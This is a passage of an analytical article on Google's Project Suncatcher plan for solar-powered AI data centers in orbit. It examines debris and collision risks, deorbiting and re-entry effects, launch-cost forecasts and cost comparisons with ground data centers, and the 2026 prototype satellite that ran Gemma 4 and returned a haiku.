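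The results also depend on satellite size. If a close approach is defined as within 70 meters instead of 35, the share of trials without one in the turning grid falls from 85 to 60 percent for a satellite that still faces the Sun. When all the satellites fail, it falls from 99.6 to 12 percent. Satellites as large as SpaceX's AI1, which has a 70-meter wingspan, would therefore need wider spacing.

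Two satellites in the cluster would collide at walking speed or less, because each moves at no more than about 1 meter per second relative to the cluster's center. The impact could break solar panels and telescopes and knock pieces loose, but it would not shatter a satellite as debris can. In the simulations, healthy satellites hold their places and don't try to dodge, so the simulated risk is higher than it would be with good avoidance software.

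### Debris from outside

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) gives a closing speed of about 10 kilometers per second between a sun-synchronous satellite and debris orbiting above the equator. At that speed, a 100-gram fragment carries 5 million joules, a little more than a kilogram of TNT releases.

Other satellites in the dawn-dusk band could approach even faster. Some cross the equator northward at dawn and others at dusk, so they follow almost the same ring in opposite directions. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would cross paths nearly head-on over the equator, at about 15 kilometers per second.

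The European Space Agency counted 44,964 tracked objects around the Earth at the end of 2025, about 25,000 of them in low Earth orbit (ESA 2026). Google's planned altitude of 650 kilometers is just above the 400 to 600 kilometers where active satellites are most concentrated. Some of the worst breakups happened higher up, such as that of the Chinese satellite Fengyun-1C at about 850 kilometers in 2007. Drag from the thin air slowly brings their fragments down through Google's altitude.

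ESA also calculated how often a typical satellite would have had a close approach in 2025 with a collision risk above one in a million. Its chart shows at most about 30 a year in sun-synchronous orbits between 400 and 1,000 kilometers. A Starlink v2 mini would exceed that risk more often because it presents an area of 105 square meters, compared with 6 for the typical satellite.

Small debris is a bigger problem because nobody can track most of it. The table combines ESA's estimates of the number of objects with a rough calculation of hits on Google's 81 satellites. The calculation assumes that all the objects are spread evenly through low Earth orbit and that half of each satellite's 105 square meters faces them.

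| Size of object | Number in orbit | Tracked | Hits on the cluster without avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 10 cm | 54,000 | mostly | about one in 20 years |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.2 million | rarely | about one a year |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 130 million | no | about 140 a year |

The true numbers could easily be a few times higher or lower, because some of the objects orbit farther out and the rest are unevenly spread. Even so, objects the cluster cannot detect would clearly hit it much more often than objects it can avoid.

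Most hits would damage only a solar panel. In McKeen and Manchester's model, the body that holds the electronics makes up about 4 percent of a satellite's area, so an object larger than a centimeter would strike the body of one of a cluster's 81 satellites about once in 20 years. Satellites totaling a gigawatt would form about 440 clusters and have roughly 20 such strikes a year.

A strike on one satellite could also endanger its neighbors. If a satellite in the middle of the cluster broke into 3,000 pieces that flew evenly in all directions, and every panel faced the explosion, about 30 pieces, or 1 percent, would hit another satellite. In Google's flat grid the panels are nearly edge-on to one another, so the number would be several times smaller. Fast pieces would cross 100 meters in about a second, leaving no time to react. Van Berkel warns of a cascade of failures among neighbors, but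 neither Google nor McKeen and Manchester have simulated one.

### The case against Google's plan

The best-known version of this criticism is Akhavan-Tafti (2025), *Google's plan to put data centers in the sky*, which Fortune published in December 2025. Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist at the University of Michigan, calls sun-synchronous orbit the most congested highway in low Earth orbit and warns that one impact could destroy the whole cluster. The article says the US Space Force tracks over 40,000 objects larger than a softball, less than 1 percent of those that could destroy a satellite. ESA's estimates imply that about 3 percent of objects larger than 1 centimeter are tracked, so the article must also count smaller pieces.

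The article predicts that the cluster would "encounter" debris larger than a grain of sand every five seconds. That may be right for all such debris passing through the cluster's space, which is mostly empty, but it cannot be the rate of hits on satellites. By the rough calculation above, a piece larger than a millimeter would pass within a kilometer of the cluster's center about every five minutes and hit a satellite every two or three days. Smaller grains would pass through more often because they are far more numerous.

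Akhavan-Tafti also points out that Starlink made 144,404 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the first half of 2025. With about 7,500 satellites, that is an annual rate of roughly 38 per satellite. The number is high partly because SpaceX is cautious. According to *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026), SpaceX moves a satellite when the risk of collision reaches one in a million, which ESA describes as usually well below the level at which operators react.

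The article's most important objection is that Google's design has no active avoidance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that the flight-control software should keep satellites from colliding, and they argue that small satellites can dodge debris more easily than one huge structure. But they don't describe how the satellites would dodge debris or estimate how often they would need to. McKeen and Manchester have since set aside enough propellant for about 50 avoidance maneuvers per satellite per year, more than Starlink's average, but they leave the planning of emergency maneuvers to later work.

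### Moving one satellite or the whole cluster

Each of the 50 maneuvers in that reserve moves a satellite by 35 meters. That is enough to avoid a failed neighbor, whose position the other satellites can measure with their lasers. The move would change the direction to a satellite 100 meters away by up to 19 degrees, which the laser mounts could probably follow.

Avoiding tracked debris requires a larger move, because a position predicted a day or more ahead can be wrong by hundreds of meters or more. A satellite that moved a kilometer along its orbit alone would have to pass its neighbors and would probably lose its links. Akhavan-Tafti concludes that the whole cluster would have to move together.

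With a day's notice, avoiding a collision is easy. A satellite that changes its forward speed by 4 millimeters per second will be a kilometer from where it would otherwise have been a day later, and the thruster in McKeen and Manchester's model needs about 13 seconds to make that change. If all 81 satellites make the same change, they keep their arrangement and the lasers stay connected. An error of 1 percent in one satellite's burn would put it 10 meters out of place by the end of the day, which it could correct. The satellites could also make the move without propellant, by tilting their panels to increase drag from the air for about 20 hours.

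With only an hour's notice, the same move is still possible but takes about 20 times as much propellant. Each satellite would have to change its forward speed by about 8 centimeters per second, which takes the thruster a little under five minutes. But NASA reports that maneuvers can take several days to plan and carry out, because operators have to settle by phone and email who will move. Its Starling 1.5 project is working on faster coordination.

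The number of alerts is harder to predict. If each of the 81 satellites had 38 alerts a year, as Starlink satellites do, the total would be about 3,100. The number of separate events would be much lower, because debris that threatens one satellite in a cluster this small usually threatens many others. Even if the whole cluster moved a kilometer for each of the 3,100 alerts, with a day's notice and a second burn to stop the drift, each satellite would have to change its velocity by a total of only about 25 meters per second a year. But the cluster would be moving almost all the time, so planning the moves would be harder than supplying the propellant.

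### Leaving orbit after five years

Google's researchers assume each satellite will last five years, after which it has to leave orbit. Akhavan-Tafti notes that a 2022 rule from the FCC, which licenses American satellites, requires operators to remove them within five years of the end of their mission. Nonbinding international guidelines from a committee of space agencies allow 25 years.

In 2023, ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects and also required that a satellite have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than a centimeter between the end of its mission and re-entry. By the earlier rough debris estimate, a dead Starlink v2 mini at 650 kilometers would exceed that risk within about a month. Google does not have to meet ESA's condition, but by that standard five years is a long time to leave such a large satellite drifting.

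Air drag alone might not bring a satellite down within the five-year limit either. McKeen and Manchester calculate that a satellite whose panels face the Sun needs a velocity change of 4.6 meters per second a year to hold its altitude at average solar activity. Without it, the satellite would sink by almost 9 kilometers in the first year and faster after that. Air density roughly doubles with every 40 kilometers of descent, so re-entry would take around seven years. A tumbling satellite experiences more drag and might come down in two or three years, but it could take ten if solar activity stayed low. A satellite with more mass for its area would take proportionally longer.

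A working satellite can come down sooner by lowering its orbit to 500 kilometers, where drag would usually bring it down within a year. This takes a velocity change of only about 80 meters per second, or 2 kilograms of propellant for a Starlink v2 mini. McKeen and Manchester's propellant budget does not include this maneuver, and a failed satellite could not perform it. If 1 percent of the 35,700 small satellites in a gigawatt system failed in orbit, more than 350 would drift down uncontrolled.

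ESA looked at satellites in low orbits that would not have come down within five years on their own. Over the past decade, between 5 and 65 percent of them met the five-year limit, depending on the year, with a rising trend. ESA considers the usual target of 90 percent too low to stop debris from accumulating and wants it close to 100 percent.

### What burns up in the atmosphere

Enough satellites like the Starlink v2 mini to provide a gigawatt of power would weigh about 20,500 tonnes. Van Berkel uses a figure of 10,000 tonnes, based on Elon Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton. If the satellites last five years, between 2,000 and 4,100 tonnes would re-enter each year. ESA puts the total mass of satellites that re-entered in 2025 at 292 tonnes.

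Some pieces of re-entering satellites may reach the ground. A common safety rule limits the chance that a re-entry will seriously injure or kill someone to 1 in 10,000. About 7,100 small satellites would re-enter every year, so if each only just met the rule, the expected number of casualties would be 0.7 a year. ESA's estimates of expected casualties from all uncontrolled re-entries in recent decades are about 0.1 a year or less. Google would need either to build satellites that burn up more completely than the rule requires or to steer them into empty ocean.

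Aluminum that burns up on re-entry turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which can stay in the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel describes a simulation by NOAA, the US agency for ocean and atmospheric research, in which 10,000 tonnes re-enter each year. When the re-entries were above the equator, the particles gathered at latitudes beyond 30 degrees north and south, 10 to 30 kilometers up. They changed temperatures higher in the atmosphere by up to about 1.5 degrees Celsius and weakened the springtime ozone hole.

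Measured by satellite mass, a gigawatt system would produce 20 to 41 percent of the 10,000 tonnes simulated. If that figure refers to the oxide itself, the share would be 15 to 31 percent, because a satellite that is 40 percent aluminum and burns up completely leaves about three-quarters of its mass as oxide. The effects may not shrink in the same proportion, and Google's near-polar satellites could re-enter at almost any latitude instead of only at the equator.

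One gigawatt would therefore add noticeably to a problem that other constellations are already creating. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues imagine terawatts, and a single terawatt of satellites that each last five years would send 2 to 4 million tonnes into the atmosphere every year, hundreds of times the amount in NOAA's simulation.

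## Mass, launch price and the cost of power in orbit

A satellite's mass matters most at launch, because launch companies charge roughly by the kilogram. The operator wants power for the chips, so the cost of putting a data center in orbit depends on the launch price per kilogram and the satellites' mass per kilowatt. Google can do little about the launch price. Its engineers can reduce the mass per kilowatt, but batteries, shielding, lasers and spare chips all add to it.

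### Launched power price

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues combine the two numbers in a measure they call launched power price. It is the cost of launching one kilowatt of solar power, spread over the years the satellite works:

Launched power price = price per kilogram × mass / (power × years in orbit)

The main example in Google's Suncatcher paper is the Starlink v2 mini, which has a mass of 575 kilograms, an estimated power of 28 kilowatts and a life of five years. That is about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt. At $3,600 per kilogram, the paper's figure for a reusable Falcon 9 today, launch costs roughly $74,000 per kilowatt, or about $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of use. At $200 per kilogram, the yearly cost is about $810 per kilowatt.

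The paper compares the cost of launch with what American data centers pay for electricity, which is 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overhead add 9 to 40 percent to what the computers use, so electricity for a kilowatt of computing costs between $570 and $3,000 a year. At $200 per kilogram, the cost of launch would fall toward the lower end of that range.

The table gives the same calculation for other satellites. The first row uses Elon Musk's target of 100 kilowatts per ton, and the fourth uses Turyshev's estimate for a satellite built for computing.

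| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt | Yearly cost per kW at $3,600/kg | Yearly cost per kW at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 kg | $7,200 | $400 |
| Starlink v2 mini | 20.5 kg | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| Computing satellite (Turyshev) | 34–59 kg | $24,500–42,500 | $1,360–2,360 |
| Iridium (12.5-year life) | 430 kg | $124,600 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | $135,800 | $7,500 |

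OneWeb and Iridium are communications satellites whose designers had little reason to maximize power, so the $7,500 figure is not a forecast for Google. But the table shows how quickly extra mass cancels the savings from cheap launches. To match the cheapest ground electricity, at $570 per kilowatt per year, a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini would need a launch price of about $140 per kilogram. A satellite with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt would need a price of about $70 per kilogram.

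### The forecast of $200 per kilogram

Google's main forecast uses a learning curve, a pattern in which the price of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. SpaceX charged at least $30,000 per kilogram, in today's money, when its first rocket flew. By the time it introduced the Falcon Heavy, it had launched about 400 tonnes and the price was about $1,800 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that the price fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubled. Solar panel prices have fallen at a similar rate for more than 40 years.

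Starting from the Falcon Heavy, the curve is:

Price = $1,800 × 0.8^D

D is the number of times the total mass has doubled since 400 tonnes. Reaching $200 takes just under 10 doublings, which brings the total to about 370,000 tonnes. Google's researchers assume that SpaceX's Starship will carry 200 tonnes, so launching that much would take about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years. If SpaceX launched only 104,000 tonnes, the price would fall to about $300, and launching a kilowatt on a Starlink v2 mini would cost about $1,200 a year.

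The researchers warn that the result is very sensitive to the starting point. Depending on the data they used, they found learning rates between 18 and 24 percent, and that range alone changes the required mass by a factor of eight. The starting date matters even more. SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, according to its prospectus as reported by Fortune (2026), so the total is now at least 7,800 tonnes. Two of the cost studies below put today's lowest price at about $1,500 per kilogram. The last row of the table starts the curve from these figures.

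| Starting point | Price fall per doubling | Further mass needed for $200/kg | Flights with 200 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800/kg, 400 tonnes | 20% | 370,000 tonnes | 1,800 |
| $1,800/kg, 400 tonnes | 24% | 100,000 tonnes | 500 |
| $1,800/kg, 400 tonnes | 18% | 860,000 tonnes | 4,300 |
| $1,500/kg, 7,800 tonnes | 20% | 4.1 million tonnes | 20,000 |

If the forecast starts from 2026, SpaceX would have to fly about 2,300 times a year to reach $200 by 2035. Google's researchers defend the earlier starting point by arguing that prices are most likely to reflect underlying costs when a new rocket appears. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on Starship repeating what the Falcon Heavy did.

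The forecast is also somewhat circular. The researchers consider such growth unlikely without large new constellations, and they suggest that AI in space could be one of them. At 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt, the 370,000 tonnes that must be launched before the price reaches $200 per kilogram would amount to 18 gigawatts of satellites. Along Google's price curve, those launches would cost about $110 billion, an average of about $290 per kilogram.

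### A second estimate, from Starship's specifications

Google's researchers also estimated what a future version of Starship would cost SpaceX to fly, using its published dimensions, engine count and payload. If SpaceX threw the rocket away after each flight, the cost would be about $460 per kilogram. If it used every part 10 times, the cost would fall to $60 or less. With 100 uses, it would fall to $15 or less if refurbishing the rocket cost about 1 percent of its value each time, as with the Falcon 9, or to $38 if refurbishing cost 15 percent. Reuse could not bring the cost below about $8 per kilogram, the price of the fuel.

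These figures are SpaceX's own costs, and customers would pay more. The highest estimates of SpaceX's profit margin are around 75 percent, which would turn a cost of $60 into a price of $240. So even if SpaceX used each rocket 10 times, an outside customer such as Google could still pay slightly more than $200.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) makes a similar calculation, assuming a payload of 150 tonnes for reusable flights. It estimates a cost of about $475 per kilogram without reuse, $228 if only the booster flies again, $93 if both stages fly 10 times and $51 if they fly 25 times. The two estimates agree closely on the expendable rocket, but Forethought allows $5 million per flight for operations and refurbishment, which keeps its estimate higher when the cost of building the rocket is spread over many flights.

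Neither estimate appears to include the cost of developing Starship. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on it, according to The News. Spreading that over Google's 370,000 tonnes would add about $40 per kilogram.

### Starship in late 2026

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th test flight. One engine on each stage shut down early, and the rocket made nearly two orbits in a shorter mission than planned, according to Boyle's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026). The next flight went further toward reuse. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning upper stage for the first time on November 14, after more than 22 hours in flight. The booster was also supposed to return to the tower, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm.

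Catching the upper stage was probably the hardest step that Google's second estimate requires, since that stage returns from orbital speed. The estimate also requires SpaceX to refly the same stage many times cheaply. Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026) notes that SpaceX has reflown boosters twice but has not shown that it can refly either stage rapidly.

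Each of the two orbital flights carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, or 52 tonnes at van Berkel's figure of 2,000 kilograms per satellite. According to The Space Review, the current version of Starship should eventually carry up to 100 tons to low Earth orbit, half the payload Google's forecast assumes. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching the same total mass would take about 370 flights a year instead of Google's 180. Rockets also carry less to a near-polar orbit like Google's than to the easiest low orbits, because the Earth's rotation doesn't help them reach it.

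SpaceX flew Starship four times between early 2026 and mid-November. Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour. Google's forecast would require a small fraction of that, but still dozens of times the present rate. SpaceX does not plan to launch AI satellites before 2028.

### Whether prices have followed the curve

Google's curve gives a price of about $690 per kilogram at 7,800 tonnes launched, but customers pay much more. The Falcon 9's list price is now $74 million, or about $3,360 per kilogram for a full load of 22 tonnes. It was $67 million in 2022 (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*), so the price has roughly kept pace with inflation instead of falling. Customers who send small satellites to sun-synchronous orbit on a shared rocket pay $7,000 per kilogram, up from $6,500 (New Space Economy).

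Even these list prices can understate the actual cost per kilogram, because few customers fill a rocket. Contrary Research points out that a company that buys a whole launch pays for all the capacity even if its satellites don't use it. Google could avoid most of that waste by filling each rocket with identical satellites.

SpaceX's own costs are much closer to the curve. Spaceflight Now cites a report that a reusable Falcon 9 launch costs the company $15 million. If the rocket carries 29 Starlink satellites of 575 kilograms each, that is about $900 per kilogram. So SpaceX seems to have kept lowering its costs, but without a strong competitor it has had little reason to pass on the savings.

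Google's plan competes with SpaceX's, but Google would have to pay SpaceX's margin when buying launches from it. If launch costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram and its margin is 75 percent, launching a kilowatt on a Starlink v2 mini would cost SpaceX about $245 per year of use and Google about $980. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect competitors such as Blue Origin to push margins down, but Forethought judges those competitors to be three to five years behind on the main milestones.

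SpaceX's prices have always dropped in steps, when a new rocket appeared, so flat prices since the Falcon Heavy don't refute the forecast. Starship should bring the next drop, but its size for customers is unknown. According to New Space Economy, SpaceX's prospectus gives no verified cost per kilogram for Starship.

### What the comparison with electricity leaves out

Google's researchers say they have not done a full economic analysis. They compare only the cost of launch with the cost of electricity on the ground, and neither is the largest expense. For a 1-gigawatt data center on Earth, Van Berkel lists about $0.6 billion a year for energy, $14 to $18 billion to build the electrical systems and $5 to $10 billion for cooling. An operator in orbit would avoid all three expenses but would have to buy satellites.

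If a satellite costs $1,000 per kilogram to build, excluding its chips, then at 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt and a life of five years, construction adds $4,100 per kilowatt per year. That is five times the cost of launching it at $200 per kilogram. Once launch is cheap, construction is the larger expense, and a lighter design reduces both.

Turyshev turns this into a test that any orbital data center has to pass:

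(L + B) × m + ground links + operations ≤ cost of infrastructure on Earth

The cost of power in orbit depends on the launch price per kilogram (L), the cost of building a kilogram of satellite (B), and the mass per kilowatt delivered to the chips (m). Turyshev estimates that infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the chips. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching a satellite can together cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, even if ground links and operations are free. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, that leaves $50 to $800 per kilogram for building the satellite. An ordinary new car, for comparison, costs roughly $25 per kilogram.

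The test ignores the electricity an orbital data center saves, which makes it too strict. But it is also too lenient, because buildings and power systems on Earth can last 20 years, during which an operator in orbit would need four generations of satellites. Adding the cost of 20 years of electricity at Google's prices and dividing the total among the four generations gives an allowance of about $130 to $625 per kilogram. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would exceed the low end of that range. Where power and construction are expensive, a cheap satellite could still pass the test.

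Google's formula spreads the launch cost over five years, so it covers launching replacement satellites but not the satellites themselves. But the operator pays for each launch at the start. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, the annual cost rises from $810 to about $1,070.

Ground stations would cost far more per kilowatt for a first cluster than for a large system. Turyshev estimates $5 to $50 million for each optical station. Ten of the cheapest would add about $22,000 per kilowatt to a 2.3-megawatt cluster, but only $50 per kilowatt to a gigawatt system. The larger system would need more than ten to send far more data, but its cost per kilowatt would still be much lower. Spare chips and their supporting hardware would add to the cost of a system of any size.

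### How well a Starlink represents a TPU satellite

Google's 28 kilowatts is the full output of new solar panels, but the ground figures are for power that reaches the computers, with overhead already added. The mass per usable kilowatt is therefore higher than 20.5 kilograms.

A satellite full of TPUs also needs parts that a Starlink lacks or has in smaller amounts. For a 100-kilowatt computing satellite, Turyshev allows 300 to 2,000 kilograms for mounting the chips and moving their heat, and 20 to 400 kilograms for shielding. The estimate includes only 5 to 80 kilograms for communications equipment, which may be too little for a satellite that aims separate telescopes at several neighbors. The whole satellite, including its solar panels, batteries and radiators, comes to 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

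Some differences favor Google. A Starlink carries large radio antennas for its internet customers, most of which a TPU satellite could do without, and it already has to shed the heat from its own electronics. But mass per kilowatt may not fall with every new generation of satellite. Van Berkel's figures work out to 30 kilograms per kilowatt for the first Starlink generation and 20 for both the v2 mini and the V3.

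### Independent estimates for a gigawatt

Van Berkel finds that launch is cheap compared with building a data center on Earth. Musk's target implies 10,000 tonnes of satellites for a gigawatt, which would cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram. A gigawatt data center on Earth costs $35 to $60 billion to build.

The two totals cover different things: the $35 to $60 billion includes $12 to $20 billion of computing hardware, which an orbital system also needs, and the $2 billion excludes the cost of the satellites. Using Van Berkel's own figures for existing Starlink satellites would double the estimated mass and raise the launch cost to $4 billion. Building 20,000 tonnes of satellites at $1,000 per kilogram would cost another $20 billion, close to the low end of the cost of infrastructure on the ground, and the operator would have to spend that again after five years.

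Forethought's estimate is more complete and still fairly favorable to orbit. It compares the cost of a gigawatt over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. On Earth, the total is $37.6 billion with grid power and $36.8 to $42.5 billion for a site that generates its own. In orbit, it is $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Forethought also assumes that the hardware becomes 17 percent lighter in the $100 case and 54 percent lighter in the $50 case. At Google's figure of $200 per kilogram, orbit would probably still cost more than Earth.

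Computing hardware makes up almost three-quarters of the $35 billion, so a fairly small increase in spending on it could erase the $2.6 billion advantage over the grid. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing capacity in orbit fails each year, and it adds extra launches, panels and radiators to compensate. But it assumes the same spending on computing hardware as on Earth, even though some of those failures come from radiation and would not happen there. If 3 percentage points of the 9 were specific to space, the operator would need about 8 percent more chips, which would cost $2 billion.

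Elbert, Werlé and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group (2026) reach a less favorable result in *Space-Based Data Centers*, which compares total costs over 20 years. They find that an orbital data center now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth. In five to ten years, with launch prices down 67 percent and satellites half as heavy, it would cost 1.5 times as much if 10 percent of satellites fail and 1.8 times as much if 30 percent do. With the full benefits of Starship and larger satellites, the ratio would fall to 1.1 to 1.2.

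| Estimate | Launch price | Mass per kilowatt | Result for orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Berkel | $200/kg | 10 kg | $2 billion per gigawatt for launch alone |
| Turyshev | left open | about 40 kg | launch and building must cost at most $250–1,000/kg |
| Forethought, cautious case | $250/kg | not stated | 28% more expensive than the grid |
| Forethought, middle case | $100/kg | not stated | 7% cheaper than the grid |
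| Elbert and colleagues, in 5–10 years | about $500/kg | about 10 kg | 50–80% more expensive |
| Elbert and colleagues, full Starship benefits | not stated | not stated | 10–20% more expensive |

Different assumptions about launch prices explain part of the disagreement. A 67 percent reduction from today's $1,500 per kilogram leaves about $500, five times the price in Forethought's middle case. The two studies' results are much closer when both assume a mature Starship.

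The larger difference is the number of chips the operator has to buy. Elbert and colleagues put the 20-year cost in orbit today at $660 to $750 million per megawatt, about half of it for GPUs and a fifth for launch. The GPUs alone would cost $330 to $375 million, more than the $230 to $300 million they estimate for an entire data center on Earth, including chips. Even with free launches, orbit would cost about twice as much as Earth. Orbit probably requires more chips because those still working when a satellite fails can't be recovered.

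That part of their model may be too pessimistic. They write that unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days, which is hard to reconcile with Google's proton test or the ordinary chips that have worked in orbit for months. But Forethought's assumption of equal spending on chips is probably too optimistic. No operator has flown enough AI chips for long enough to measure how many survive five years. The survival rate could affect Google's costs as much as the price of a Starship launch.

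## What the test launches are meant to show

Google's first satellite is mainly meant to check that AI chips work in orbit at all, and Beals described it to NPR as "a very minimal test." It carries only four TPUs and has a planned mission of one year, so it will add only a little to what engineers know about how long the chips survive there. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, the feature that most distinguishes its design from its rivals' plans.

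### From the test stand to the first answer

Planet, which operates more than 200 satellites, built the spacecraft with Google. Planet said in 2025 that the prototypes would use the same bus as its planned Owl satellites, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot*. A bus is the standard body of a satellite, with its power supply, steering and radio.

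The trip to orbit takes about 10 minutes and is rough on equipment designed for a server room. The satellite as a whole experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity, and individual parts, such as the TPUs, can experience 50 to 100 times. At 100 times gravity, a 1-kilogram heatsink pulls on its mounting as hard as 100 kilograms would on the ground. Rojas takes these figures from Beals's *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (2026), which Google published a week before the launch. To prepare, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes at the frequencies of a rocket launch and put it in a vacuum chamber that imitates the temperatures of space.

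On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried Google's satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on Transporter-18, a flight shared with more than 100 other spacecraft. Google soon made contact and found the satellite operating as expected, according to China Daily's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). Google's engineers then spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems.

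In the last week of October, as the satellite passed over a ground station, engineers sent the first prompt to Gemma 4, a Google language model they had loaded onto it before launch. The model's haiku came down over Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's own systems.

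Beals announced the result on October 30 as the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit." The claim is limited to TPUs, and Starcloud had already run a Gemma model in space on its Nvidia H100. The result shows that at least one TPU and the computer that supplies its data survived the launch and worked. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) goes much too far in concluding that Google has confirmed the viability of large AI data centers in space.

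A poem is also a poor test of whether a chip calculates correctly, because it has no single right answer. To find silent errors, engineers have to run calculations with known results and compare the numbers. When Stanciuc reported on the haiku on November 1, Google had yet to run its heat and radiation tests.

### Why only one chip runs at a time

The satellite can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes, which Stanciuc attributes to its power supply of at most 1 kilowatt. Some of that power goes to the satellite's own systems and the TPU's host computer. NPR had reported a limit of 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Power and heat could both limit the runs. Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite apparently charges a battery between runs. A 20-minute run at 1 kilowatt would use a third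 of a kilowatt-hour, which a battery weighing a few kilograms can store.

The short runs also complicate communication with the ground, which is already difficult (Сизов, 2026, *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*). Engineers have to schedule each run around the battery, chip temperature and the next contact with a ground station.

### From two prototypes to three

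In November 2025, Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 to test the chips and the use of laser links for machine learning tasks spread over several satellites. In May, Quartz (2026) still described a plan for two prototypes. By October, Google had put one satellite in orbit and planned two more for 2027. It has not said whether those two will share a rocket.

The new plan separates the chip test from the laser test. Google gets its first results from orbit months earlier, but the laser test has moved from early 2027 to an unspecified date that year. Stanciuc reports that Google will launch the two satellites if the chips on the first one hold up. The pair will also have more power, and *구글 첫 우주데이터센터 AI가 보낸 시 한편…"아래로는 푸른 구슬* (문, 2026) describes them as twins with high-performance TPUs.

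This order lets engineers correct a bad chip mounting or a weak radiator before flying it again, but leaves them little time. The first satellite's planned year ends in October 2027. Satellites that launch in 2027 probably have to be well into construction before then, so Google can use the early results in their design, but probably not the full year's results.

Google has not announced any flights between the launch of the pair and that of a full cluster. Rojas writes that the company has not said when or whether the project will move beyond prototypes. Quartz reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in November 2025 that Google would start with "tiny racks of machines" and scale up from there, and that orbital data centers would seem more normal in about a decade.

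The table matches the two steps to the main demands of the design.

| Demand | First satellite, 2026 | Two satellites, planned for 2027 | Untested after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that keep working | four TPUs, planned for one year | more TPUs, number not announced | thousands of chips for five years |
| Cooling | one TPU for 15 to 20 minutes | higher power | dozens of TPUs per satellite, if the pair carries fewer |
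| Laser links | none | one connection | several neighbors per satellite |
| Close flight | none | one pair, if they fly close together | 81 satellites, with failures among them |
| Network | none | two satellites exchanging data | traffic that passes through other satellites |
| Ground link | short prompts and answers | not announced | data-center traffic by laser |
| Cost | weight of a prototype | weight of a more powerful prototype | mass production and cheap launches |

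### What a year with four chips can reveal

Based on Google's proton test on the ground, a chip that runs continuously would have about nine silent errors a year. If the satellite completes one 20-minute run per orbit, one of its chips will be working about a fifth of the time. Google should then expect about two silent errors over the mission, with roughly one chance in six of none. Two errors would be too few to measure a rate, because the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

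Engineers could collect errors faster by running a chip on every pass through the heavy proton radiation over the South Atlantic. The chip might then record most of the nine errors, enough to show whether the prediction was wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

The satellite's altitude matters for this comparison. Information Age puts it at 800 kilometers, where it would receive more radiation than Google's planned cluster at 650. That figure may be wrong, since SpaceX's shared flights usually release satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers. Google's engineers can correct for the actual altitude, but outsiders need to know it to interpret any error count Google publishes.

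Slow radiation damage should not appear at all. At the dose Google calculated for its cluster, the chips will absorb about 150 rad in a year, a thirteenth of the amount at which their memory first became unreliable in the beam. Even if all four chips keep working, the result will therefore reveal little about how they would perform in a fifth year. A failure from slow damage within the year would mean that Google had badly misjudged either the dose or the chips' tolerance.

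Orbit also exposes the chips to heavy particles, which were absent from the proton beam and can cause destructive short circuits. But these can happen only while a chip has power. With one chip running a fifth of the time, the mission will accumulate about 1,800 hours of chip operation in a year. A cluster of 2,600 chips would reach that in about 40 minutes.

Four chips are also too few to show how many spares Google would need. The chance that all four survive a year is 87 percent if 3.3 percent of chips fail annually, the rate derived from Meta's records, and still 41 percent if 20 percent fail. Their survival would therefore be consistent with both a system that hardly needs spares and one that would lose about two-thirds of its chips in five years.

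More chips on the two satellites could make it much easier to tell the lower failure rate from the higher one. With 32 TPUs on each, Google could expect about two failures in the first year at the lower rate and about 13 at the higher one.

A small test is more informative about cooling, because heat follows well-known laws. If the temperatures measured in orbit match Google's calculations for one chip, engineers can trust the same method more when designing for dozens. Information Age describes pumped fluid loops on the satellite, but Google's technical paper describes cooling without moving parts as preferable, and NPR mentions only pipes and radiators. If there are pumps on board, the flight will also test whether they last.

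### What two satellites can show about 81

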